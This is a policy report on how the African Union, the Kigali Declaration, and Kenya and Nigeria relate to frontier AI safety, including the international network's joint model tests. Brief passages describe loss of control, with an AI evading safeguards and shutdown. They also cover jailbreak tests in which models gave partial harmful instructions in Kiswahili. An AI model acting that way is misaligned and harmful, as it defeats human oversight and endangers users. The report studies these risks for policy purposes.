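# African governments, the African Union and frontier AI safety

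## Two agendas for AI, and the argument that they conflict

African governments and the African Union (AU), the organisation of 55 African member states, treat artificial intelligence (AI) mostly as a means of development and as a source of harms that people already suffer. Another strand of AI policy, which grew out of the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023, focuses on the severe damage that the most advanced AI models could do. Several researchers and commentators, many of them African, argue that governments' attention to these risks pushes African priorities aside. The dispute is partly about facts, such as who builds AI and who writes its rules, and partly about terminology.

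### Frontier AI and AI already in use

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those behind services such as ChatGPT. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as models whose capabilities may pose severe risks to public safety.

Frontier safety is the work of preventing severe harm from frontier AI models. One common worry is that a model might give someone without laboratory training the missing steps for making a dangerous pathogen. Others include large cyberattacks carried out with a model's help, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its operators cannot correct or stop.

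Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, set the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues largely keep the death threshold but reject the dollar one, because the same loss is a much larger share of some economies than of others. Damage of $200 billion would equal about 6 per cent of the United Kingdom's yearly output and about 150 per cent of Kenya's. They propose 5 per cent of a country's gross domestic product instead. They also count a harm as a severe AI risk only if it comes suddenly and would not have happened without frontier AI.

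Deployment harms are harms from AI systems already in use, such as bias, disinformation, surveillance and job loss. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Ethiopia during the Tigray War, where deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech on social media worsened ethnic conflict, and Meta's automated moderation system failed to flag hateful and violent posts. Neither the fake and hateful content nor the moderation failure required a model capable of designing a weapon.

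The same model can do both kinds of damage. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary-care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Suppose such a tool gave slightly wrong advice and caused 1,000 deaths over ten years. Ireri and colleagues, who discuss a death toll of that size and pace, would rather call it a societal impact of AI than a severe AI risk, even if frontier AI was the cause. Their reason is practical, since slow harms need different methods of study, but this classification can leave a large number of deaths outside frontier safety because of their timing.

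Responsible AI is a broader term than frontier safety. It means developing and using AI in ways that respect human rights and ethical principles, so it covers privacy, fairness and labour conditions as well as dangerous capabilities. The Global Index on Responsible AI (the Index) compares countries' laws, policies and activity in this field.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The tests are called evaluations. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can deceive or manipulate people. Propensity evaluations look at what it tends to do by default when it has a choice. Control evaluations check whether safeguards still hold when a model tries to get round them. The British institute, now named the AI Security Institute, lists its main subjects as cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, criminal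 misuse and autonomous systems.

Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, points out that these institutes depend on voluntary arrangements with developers for access to the models they test, often before public release. A government outside such arrangements has to rely on evidence from others. Several institutes cooperate through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), launched in November 2024. Segun and colleagues, writing in August 2025, found no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa.

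### African states as users of frontier AI

The AU can coordinate its members' positions on AI, but its strategies do not bind them. It adopted the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the Strategy) in July 2024. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the Strategy as "non-binding guidance" on which a binding regional instrument could later build. Until one exists, each government decides how much of the Strategy to put into law. The same is true of the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence (the Declaration), signed in Kigali on 4 April 2025.

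Most of these governments encounter frontier AI as users. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Institutions in the United States contributed to 50 of them, those in China to 30 and those in South Korea to 5. The published breakdown covers only selected places, none of them an African country. The underlying list, which the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand, is not exhaustive. It could well be missing smaller models for African languages, though a frontier model would be much harder to overlook.

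Computing power is similarly distributed. The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap* cites an estimate by Guy Zibi of the research firm Xalam Analytics that Africa holds roughly 0.2 per cent of the world's computing resources for AI. The property consultancy Knight Frank, in *Data Centres* (2026), counted 410 megawatts of working capacity in African data centres of all kinds in 2025, about 0.7 per cent of the world's 59,962. It expects African capacity to grow by about 86 per cent by 2027, compared with about 55 per cent worldwide, which would raise Africa's share to only about 0.8 per cent.

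This position limits what an African regulator can do. With no frontier developer based in the country, it has nobody to inspect when a model is being trained or considered for release. It can still set conditions on purchase and use through rules on data protection, public procurement or consumer credit, but a policy agenda about the design and testing of models is largely outside its reach.

### Three meanings of "AI safety"

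The phrase "AI safety" has at least three meanings in this debate. It can mean securing AI systems against intruders who want to steal a model or tamper with its data, protecting against harms from deployed systems, or preventing catastrophe, which is frontier safety.

Segun and colleagues call the first meaning "AI security" and use "AI safety" very broadly, to mean preventing any unintended harm, from technical failures to large-scale social and economic effects, so that mass unemployment counts as a safety problem. According to EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), Samuel Segun also resisted a narrowly technical reading of the word at a June 2025 webinar, where the hosts asked whose safety is at stake. The Bletchley summit, by contrast, made "AI safety" familiar to governments as a phrase about frontier models.

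The names of institutions add to the confusion. Britain's AI Security Institute works on much more than protecting systems from intruders, including chemical and biological risks and autonomous systems, which fall under preventing catastrophe.

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, divide the field differently. They distinguish "proximate" safety, which covers near-term problems such as disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime, from "structural" safety, which covers problems that develop more slowly and are harder to solve. The structural problems include AI systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare, the concentration of power in a few states or companies, and the weakening of democratic accountability. This category is broader than frontier safety, and a government worried about dependence on foreign technology firms could see its own concerns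 in it.

Much of the dispute depends on which meaning of "AI safety" a speaker has in mind. A researcher thinking of engineered pathogens may say that African governments neglect AI safety, and a minister who has just steered a data protection law through parliament may deny it, even though they agree on the facts. Similarly, an institute may declare a model "safe" after finding that it gives no useful help with weapons, without ever testing whether it can translate a prescription. Orembo cites a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that machine translation has mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides, and observes that tests of frontier models seldom cover the languages in which such errors happen.

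### The argument in three premises

Critics of the frontier agenda seldom lay their case out in steps, but it comes down to three premises:

1. African governments' priorities and frontier safety address different problems.
2. African governments have little say over the frontier agenda.
3. Attention to frontier safety comes at the expense of more urgent African needs.

The argument concludes that the frontier framing sidelines African priorities, and all three premises matter. If the agendas merely addressed different problems, both could be pursued at once, as road safety and vaccination are. The lack of a say would explain why the frontier agenda does not change to accommodate African concerns. The agendas conflict only if attention is limited, so that more attention to one means less for the other.

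The fullest recent statement is a July 2026 article by Liz Orembo, who works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee drafting Kenya's AI policy. She distinguishes model risks, which arise from what an AI system is capable of, from deployment risks, which arise when an institution uses the system on real people. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of finance, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, and an automated welfare system with no route of appeal. A model could pass every frontier test and still do harm in such settings. She adds that the usual safety instruments, such as transparency reports and voluntary commitments, depend on working courts, strong data protection authorities and a press able to expose failures. Without those, disclosure has few consequences. Orembo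 calls the frontier concerns legitimate, but objects that the international agenda measures model risks and overlooks deployment risks.

The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury made a related case in *Foreign Policy* in September 2024. The Berkman Klein Center's *What the Global AI Governance Conversation Misses* (2024) summarises her thesis as being that the debate on AI governance has not fully accommodated the perspectives and needs of "global majority" countries (a term that covers most of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Chowdhury asked developers to build strong safeguards for people who are meeting AI content for the first time. Segun and colleagues cite the article as a source of calls for an AI safety institute in Africa, which suggests that she wanted safety work extended rather than reduced.

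In her *Foreign Policy* article *AI Is Bad News for the Global South* (2024), Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Centre on AI Governance, explains why she thinks the other needs are urgent. The article is about economics and does not discuss frontier safety. She cites a forecast by the consulting firm PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with 84 per cent of the gain going to China, North America and Europe and 8 per cent to Africa, Oceania and the smaller Asian markets together. She also expects automation to draw outsourced work back to rich countries. Adams makes the link to safety in the paper she wrote with Segun and colleagues. They warn that as influential states concentrate on the technical side of AI safety, global governance may overlook AI's social and economic effects, to the harm of the regions most exposed to them. They present this as a risk and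 have not measured it. AI4D's profile *Rachel Adams* lists her as a lead drafter of the Strategy.

Other authors focus on who decides. Okolo and Raji argue that Western states and companies dominate AI rulemaking and often sideline everyone else's priorities. They object to a pattern in which poorer countries participate only at the margins or sign agreements that others have already drafted. An opinion article in the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2026) makes the same complaint, that powerful countries discuss standards in exclusive forums and treat their own interests as universal. Governments have voiced it too. According to Orembo, at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, a South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries, and a delegate from Pakistan complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing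 the safety standards.

The claim that frontier safety diverts attention is less often stated explicitly. Iluobe and Selvan describe a version in which AI safety is "something of a luxury good", so a government short of clinics, schools and power lines acts rationally by keeping its few officials away from risks that look distant or uncertain. They report this reasoning without fully accepting it. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, makes the milder demand that AI risks that matter to developing countries get equal weight. In a comment on an online forum, Anthonio Oladimeji recalls that talk of existential risk "lands poorly" with Nigerian government officials, who see it as somebody else's problem, but that they are immediately receptive to talk of economic sovereignty. This is one practitioner's impression, and Oladimeji does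 not think that national interests and the reduction of catastrophic risk are separate causes.

*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) defends the opposing view that investment in AI safety and security supports innovation and long-term development. Ireri and colleagues add that frontier systems could cause severe harm through Africa's overstretched and interdependent infrastructure, in ways that tests designed in Western settings may never examine.

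## What the African Union strategy and the Kigali declaration put first

The Strategy and the Declaration are the best test of the first premise, that African priorities and frontier safety address different problems, because in them nearly all African governments jointly state what they want from AI. Both texts put economic development first, but the Strategy overlaps with the Bletchley agenda more than the premise suggests, partly because it borrows a list of threats from the British government.

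### A development plan with a section on risk

The African Union's Executive Council, made up of ministers from the member states, adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* at a session in Accra on 18–19 July 2024. Work on the strategy began in 2019, when an AU committee on communication and technology asked member states to form a working group on a common African position. UNESCO gave technical support, and the AU held online consultations in April 2024.

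The AU strategy's summary sets out five focus areas: capturing AI's benefits, addressing its risks, building capabilities (electricity, broadband, data centres, datasets and skills), cooperating within Africa and beyond, and attracting investment. A later list in the strategy adds governance as a sixth. Under these areas, the strategy lists fifteen action areas. Eight concern spreading AI or building the means to develop it, such as adoption by government and business, support for start-ups, and research. Four deal mainly with preventing harm, through regulation, information integrity, ethical principles, and technical standards for safety and security. The other three cover cooperation and Africa's part in global governance. This grouping is rough, since the AU also wants regulation to promote growth, but the emphasis on spreading and developing AI is clear.

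Agriculture, health and education are the AU's top three sectors for AI adoption. Its economic case starts from an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) could add $2.2 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. The AU calculates that Africa would gain $110 billion to $220 billion a year if it captured 5 per cent of that. The 5 per cent is an assumption, and the AU concedes that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa "is lacking". The benefits at the centre of the Strategy are forecasts, as are the harms that worry frontier safety researchers, which critics often call speculative.

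The Strategy sorts the risks of AI into four classes:

- Environmental risks are the electricity and water that data centres use, the resulting emissions, and electronic waste.
- System-level risks are bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy.
- Structural risks are gender inequality, job losses, the gap in access to AI (the "AI divide") and threats to intellectual property.
- Risks to African values include disinformation, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance, foreign influence and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

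None of the four classes clearly covers a model that helps someone make a pathogen, or one that its operators cannot stop. Iluobe and Selvan also use the term "structural", but for a different category from the AU's.

The four classes have since had some influence. The Global Center on AI Governance, two of whose staff took part in the drafting, adopts them in its *Submission to the UN call for written input* for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Center's introduction to its analysis of the Strategy summarised the risks as those "related to gender, human rights and cybersecurity" (Global Center on AI Governance, 2024).

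### The borrowed list of threats

The Strategy's section on safety and security opens with a narrow definition of safety as security against intruders. Under this definition, systems are safe and secure when "non-authorised and maleficent actors cannot access them", when no data breaches occur, and when operators quickly find and contain any breach. A medical chatbot that no outsider could tamper with would meet the definition even if it regularly recommended the wrong dose.

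The AU soon departs from this definition. The next paragraph adds disinformation, hate speech, gender-based violence and illegal surveillance, and a list of threats from generative AI follows. The footnote to the list cites the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, one of three papers the government prepared for the Bletchley summit. The AU's wording follows the British summary almost phrase by phrase, with a few additions.

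| Type of risk | In the British summary | Added by the AU |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Cyber-attacks, fraud, scams, impersonation, child sexual abuse images | Technology-facilitated gender-based violence, illegal surveillance |
| Political and social | Synthetic media that erode democratic engagement and trust in government | Nothing |
| Physical | Generative AI built into physical systems, including critical infrastructure | Military systems |

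The additions fit African concerns, and the last one fills a gap, since the British paper explicitly excludes military uses. The omissions matter more for the first premise. The AU's list leaves out two warnings that the UK government gives further down in its paper. One is that generative AI can assemble knowledge for attacks with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, although attackers would still need components, equipment and hands-on experience. The other is that terrorists could use the technology for recruitment and for planning attacks.

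The AU's drafters may have missed both warnings simply because they worked from the British paper's summary, and the warnings appear only in its body. But they also left out two points that are in the summary. One is that generative AI would let less skilled attackers do things they couldn't do before. The other is the "significant potential for technological surprise", meaning that new and unforeseen threats were almost certain to emerge. These two points come closest to the reasoning behind frontier safety, which is largely about preparing for capabilities that nobody has yet seen in use.

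The annex that the AU cited did not cover loss of control. The UK government's main discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, covered it along with misuse and societal harms, as the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* explains. *Frontier AI* was background for the summit, not a statement of British policy. In a companion paper on future risks, the UK government noted that many experts considered loss of control highly unlikely, because an AI system would have to outpace the safeguards against it, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off.

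Judging by the list, the first premise is partly right. Cyber-attacks, synthetic media and attacks on critical infrastructure concern both the AU and the British government, while weapons of mass destruction and loss of control appear only in the British papers. The two governing bodies' concerns overlap this much because British officials were also writing about familiar harms. In the annex, they judged digital risks, which include fraud and scams, to be the most likely and most damaging up to 2025.

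The British forecast covered about eighteen months and ended in 2025, the year the AU planned to start carrying out the Strategy. The Strategy runs to 2030 but relies on that forecast's list of threats. The AU does say that governments must assess the risks "on an ongoing basis", so it could update the list without revising the whole document.

### Where the Strategy reaches further

Several recommendations in the Strategy go well beyond data breaches and disinformation. The most striking is that the AU Commission, the organisation's executive arm, should lead Africa's participation in debates about "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It appears in a passage on Africa's weak representation in international forums. The actions listed under it cover coordination, training for diplomats, common positions before major meetings, and a web portal for AI events, but none deals with catastrophic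 risk itself. The AU was asking to take part in the discussion before it had a position to present.

The AU's second, more specific proposal is for an independent regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that seek to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with the potential to affect African societies significantly. A review before development begins would be stricter than the voluntary testing that AI safety institutes carry out. But a company training a model in California has no obligation to apply to an African board. The board would have more influence if governments refused to buy systems it had not approved. The AU also recommends standards for public procurement, but does not link them to the board's approval.

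The Strategy also describes how an AI system could wrongly predict a conflict, leading one side to raise its military readiness and the other to respond in kind, and so helping to cause the conflict it predicted. This is a severe risk by most definitions, and it exists even if Africa builds no frontier models. The AU recommends an expert group to assess AI's impact on peace and security. It also cites a communiqué of its Peace and Security Council, the body responsible for preventing and managing conflicts, in connection with a common African position on how international law applies in cyberspace. That position describes cyber-attacks as a growing threat to peace.

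The plan's other safety institutions are a centre of excellence and an annual conference on AI safety and security. The centre would analyse risks in the digital space and risks to political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure. Its stated remit does not include testing models, so it would differ from the African safety institute some researchers want. The AU also calls for African-led research on the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI, and for "red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

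A less noticed proposal is a public register of the AI systems in use in each member state. It would list the people each system may affect, any incidents, and ways to complain. This comes close to what Orembo finds missing from the international agenda. The register could also help frontier safety, because a record of incidents with widely used models would be useful evidence for anyone testing them.

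Researchers disagree about whether this is enough. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) expect the risks of advanced AI to hit Africa disproportionately hard, and argue that the region must build its own expert capacity. If they are right, the four classes of risk leave out dangers that African governments have strong reasons to study, whatever Western governments prioritize.

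The best reply is that the AU was correcting an imbalance. *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*, published by Research ICT Africa in September 2025, blames many of AI's harms to Africans on design processes that exclude them, in an industry concentrated in rich countries. On this view, a list that starts with bias, jobs and language addresses concerns missing from the international agenda. The reply justifies what the AU included, but it is a weaker defence of the omissions, since the drafters could have added a fifth class of risk in one paragraph. Research ICT Africa also does not defend the Strategy as it stands, and cites a finding of severe gaps in technical capacity, governance and participation. Both groups of researchers want Africa to have more expertise in AI safety, and they differ mainly over which harms the experts should study first.

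### The Declaration

Nine months after Accra, ministers and officials signed the Global AI Summit on Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in Kigali. At the summit, AU Commission chairperson Mahmoud Ali Youssouf emphasised the AU's commitment to making Africa a leader in the global AI revolution, according to ENA's *African Union Champions AI for Africa’s Socioeconomic Transformation* (2025).

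The published list of 54 signatories includes 52 states and two organisations, the AU and Smart Africa (an alliance of some 40 African states that promotes digital development). The three AU members missing from the list are the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic.

The signatories of the Kigali declaration made commitments under seven headings. On talent, they promised AI education for young people at all levels, stronger PhD programmes and public training in AI literacy. On data, they promised shared African datasets and open AI models, with rules to protect privacy. For computing power, they want regional data centres joined by a fast continental network that universities and start-ups can afford to use. To build a market, they would set up hubs for new companies and follow an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI.

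The largest promise comes under the fifth heading, investment. It is a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would draw on public, private and philanthropic money, though the Declaration names no contributors and sets no date. Under governance, the signatories support national policies in line with the Strategy and a platform for sharing what works. Under the last heading, institutional cooperation, they endorse an Africa AI Council to help shape the continent's position in the AI economy.

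There is very little on safety, and the word does not appear in the Declaration. One guiding principle reads "Safeguards must be implemented to prevent harm", then covers privacy, transparency and human dignity. The fund is meant to create a "safe, inclusive, and competitive African AI economy". The signatories also promise robust cybersecurity for data centres and endorse a scientific panel to promote research on "the risks, opportunities, and socio-economic impact of AI in Africa". The panel's members could choose to study frontier risks but are not required to.

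The preamble acknowledges the "foundational outcomes" of the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. The signatories call all three "AI Summits", although the first was officially the AI Safety Summit. They evidently saw no contradiction between the summits and their own plans, but their commitments include almost none of the summits' safety content. The Declaration supports the first premise more strongly than the Strategy does. It has no counterpart to the Strategy's ethics board, centre of excellence or line on existential risk.

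### What exists as the first phase ends

The AU planned to carry out the Strategy in two phases, with the first, in 2025 and 2026, for governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising, training, and setting up an advisory board and centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects start in 2028. The first phase is almost over, and progress is much easier to see on the development items than on the safety items.

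The Africa AI Council has advanced furthest. Smart Africa's steering committee approved it on 3 April 2025, the day before the signing in Kigali (We Are Tech Africa, *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council*, 2025). At that year's UN-backed Internet Governance Forum, a speaker listed computing power first among the Council's tasks (IGF, *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*, 2025).

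Smart Africa named the Africa AI Council's members in November 2025. A press release, allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), lists seven ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe, and eight independent members. The independents include the head of Google's sub-Saharan business, the head of Orange's business in the Middle East and Africa, a Microsoft executive, the Gates Foundation's Africa director and Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria. Google develops frontier models, so the Council has at least one direct link to a frontier developer, though through a regional business manager.

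By December 2026 the Council had six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. None is dedicated to safety, although the governance group could take it on. In May 2025 Wiaterek and colleagues had asked the Council to set up a temporary working group on AI safety. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) describes a new network, announced on 1 December, that will bring in outside experts to help the six groups with one specific question at a time.

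It is unclear whether the $60 billion fund has raised any money. Other sponsors have started smaller schemes. The UN's development agency, the UNDP, launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative with the African Development Bank and other partners in February 2026, and its officials visited the bank in October to move the scheme "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). The scheme will begin in five countries, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026). The United Arab Emirates is backing a $1 billion programme for education, agriculture and infrastructure, according to *UAE commits $1 billion to AI projects in Africa* (Njaaga).

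In November 2026 the development bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another fund, of $10 billion. *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026) describes it as part of a wider $50 billion plan. The size of the proposal suggests that the Kigali fund had not met the need. African leaders do have a political interest in AI, which was the main topic when they met in Nairobi in May 2026, according to *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026).

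National strategies have multiplied. The AU counted six countries with stand-alone strategies in July 2024. By September 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted twelve national strategies and three national policies. The two counts may use different criteria, and some governments were already drafting before the AU acted, so the Strategy accounts for only part of the increase.

In September 2025 Research ICT Africa described Africa's own AI safety mechanisms as "missing", and it is not clear whether the AU has since held its safety conference, designated the centre of excellence or formed a working expert group on AI, peace and security. Njaaga reports in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* that the Africa Public Interest AI Council, a separate organisation from the similarly named Council, will advise governments on matters such as data ownership, local languages and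 risks to democracy. Those subjects are closer to responsible AI than to frontier safety.

Weak follow-through is a wider problem at the AU. The Bennett School (2025) at the University of Cambridge studied 99 AU documents and found non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination on AI. The development items have outside sponsors to make up for this, including Smart Africa, the development bank, UN agencies and Gulf governments. The safety items depend much more on the AU itself, and a conference or a centre of excellence offers investors no return. The slow progress on safety may therefore reflect a lack of willing funders at least as much as African governments' views of the risks.

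## Kenya and Nigeria in the international safety forums

The second premise is that African governments have little say over the frontier AI agenda. Most have never taken part in the forums that discuss it. Kenya and Nigeria have taken part from the start, and Kenya also belongs to the group of governments that test models together, so if the premise is wrong about any African government, it should be wrong about Kenya's.

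### Three African signatures at Bletchley Park

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the joint declaration of the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists three African states, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but not the African Union.

The signatories saw particular risks in frontier AI, from both deliberate misuse and problems of control, and warned that it could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also called fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and deceptive content "critically important" issues. They welcomed policies that would help developing countries strengthen their AI capacity and help close the development gap.

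The commitments focused more on frontier risk than the list of concerns did. The signatories set out an agenda for frontier risk that included shared research, tools for safety testing and an international scientific network. They promised cooperation on other harms only in general terms, and mostly welcomed work already under way elsewhere. Their text did not commit any money to developing countries, but Britain and its partners separately launched an £80 million collaboration on AI for development at the summit, beginning in Africa, with £38 million from a British programme, according to the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023).

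Signing a joint text reveals little about what a government wants, but Nigeria has briefly stated its own position. Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’* quotes the summit speech of Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister for the digital economy. He first called AI a "historical opportunity" to spread knowledge for global development, then said its development must be safe, ethical and inclusive. In a separate statement carried by Arise News, he said policymakers' duty is to ensure that Nigeria can take part in creating value from AI. Neither quotation mentions catastrophic risk.

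Kenya's delegation left even less of a public record. The official announcement, the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), names Kenya among the endorsing countries but quotes only the British, French and South Korean governments and the King. Condia linked Kenya's signature to the country's recent action, on privacy and security grounds, against Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned people's eyes. That is a journalist's interpretation, and there seems to be no public statement from the delegation to compare it with.

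### The summits change subject

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also joined the ministers' statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. African participation widened in Paris in February 2025. The AU Commission and several more governments, including those of Morocco, Senegal and South Africa, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI there, though the United States and the United Kingdom did not endorse it.

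In Nation.Africa's *Kenya must take lead in shaping the future of AI* (2025), Kenya's ICT minister, William Kabogo, and its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, picked out what their government liked about the Paris summit's outcome: narrower digital divides, respect for human rights, better jobs and less environmental damage. Their own three principles for the summit were local relevance, inclusivity and sustainability. Kenya and Nigeria also backed Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI that started with $400 million. Kabogo and Thigo talked to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at the summit about support for Kenyan start-ups, which suggests they saw a frontier developer mainly as a source of tools and training.

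The summit agenda had therefore moved a long way towards African concerns in fifteen months. It moved because the subject changed, but African governments gained little control over frontier safety as a result. By then a smaller group of governments, the Network, had taken on much of the technical work on testing models.

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 brought the two subjects closer together. The African Observatory on Responsible AI, a group of researchers and not an official body, notes that the summit's Frontier AI Commitments aim to expand the evidence on how frontier AI is used and tested in developing countries. It thinks the commitments still need stronger implementation.

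### How the Network works

Representatives of ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their mission statement describes them as safety institutes and "government mandated offices", a phrase that could cover a country without an institute (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

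They gave themselves four tasks:

- Research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with results shared where appropriate.
- Testing, including joint exercises and common good practice.
- Guidance on how to interpret test results.
- Inclusion of countries in all regions and at all levels of development, by sharing information and tools.

The Network is a forum, so its members can agree on methods but cannot order a developer to change or withhold a model. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on measurement science that should build public trust and so encourage adoption. The name no longer includes the word "safety", and the announcement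 does not repeat the fourth founding task.

Thigo represents Kenya. President William Ruto appointed him special envoy on technology in March 2024, and InterMedia describes his office as a link between domestic policy and global negotiations. His public remarks on safety are mostly about access and cooperation. At the launch he said that the Network should ensure the benefits of innovation are "accessible to all nations" (Mabonga, *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*). He also warned that fragmented governance "could hold back innovation" (KBC, *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*). At a Kenyan workshop on AI principles he called for models that reflect the country's languages and cultures (KICTANet, *Kenya AI Statement of Principles Workshop*). He does not mention engineered pathogens or loss of control in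 any of these remarks. He uses "safety" in a sense closer to responsible AI than to frontier safety, although he represents Kenya in a body set up to study advanced models.

### What Kenya did in the joint tests

The Network has published reports on three joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines these reports to establish who did what in each test.

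| Test | Subject | Members recorded as running models | Kenya's recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | One model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three benchmarks | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | None |
| Second, February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages; cybersecurity | Singapore, United Kingdom, Japan, Australia | Reviewing answers in Kiswahili (Swahili) and writing the analysis |
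| Third, July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks, fraud, cybersecurity | Singapore, United Kingdom, France, South Korea, Australia, European Union | Ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation; Kiswahili translation, review and analysis; help with the cybersecurity analysis |

The second test shows what Kenya's language work involved. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members translated about 700 English prompts into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore's institute gave the prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and used a third model to score the answers. Reviewers who knew each language then checked the scores, and their judgment overrode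 the third model's when they disagreed with it.

Safeguards in other languages were slightly weaker than in English, usually by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. In Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. They also produced more invented or garbled text in Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu than in languages with more training data. Adan and colleagues report that the two models' Kiswahili results differed by up to 31 percentage points. Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative because they rest on one run per language and few reviewers. Still, an English-only test would have missed the Kiswahili failures, which matter both to people worried about misuse and to a Kenyan regulator worried about ordinary users.

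The third test covered agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The Network published it alongside a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The models that scored results automatically disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Adan and colleagues report that disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories of risk, so a government that relied on automatic scores alone would know least about safety in those languages.

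### Does Kenya have a safety institute?

Researchers describe Kenya's status differently. Segun and colleagues found that Africa had no AI safety institute in August 2025. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, refer to "Kenya's AI Safety Institute" and say it has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, though they found no record of it having its own computing power. Sumaya Nur Adan and Joanna Wiaterek co-wrote both papers. Any change between the two papers was probably too small to explain the difference, because the later paper also uses the title for Kenya's work in the 2025 tests.

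Stephanie Kasaon, one of four Kenyans credited in the second test, also co-wrote the paper by Segun and colleagues, which lists her affiliation as the AI Action Lab. Kenya may therefore have staffed its part of the tests at least partly with outside researchers, a sensible option for a government office. Kenya most likely has a small official team that fills an institute's seat in the Network, but not the laboratory that "institute" suggests in Britain or Singapore.

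Kenya's national AI policy is also unfinished. In September 2026 an official of the country's ICT Security Directorate said that a draft was still being validated and that public consultation would follow (Kimaiyo, 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*). He was speaking at a presentation of the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed scientific review, where the British High Commissioner praised the UK's partnership with Kenya on AI safety. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all nominated advisers to the report's 2025 edition, so Nigeria still has a link to the debate on frontier AI even though it is outside the Network.

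### How much influence membership brings

There is a good case that Kenya has gained a voice. It had no recorded part in the pilot, but eight months later it designed tasks for the third test. France was the only other member not leading that test to contribute new tasks. Kenya added fraud, phishing and impersonation, which are everyday dangers in a country where people do much of their banking by phone. Both later reports credit Kenyan staff as authors. No other African government has had a comparable chance to change what an international test of AI models measures.

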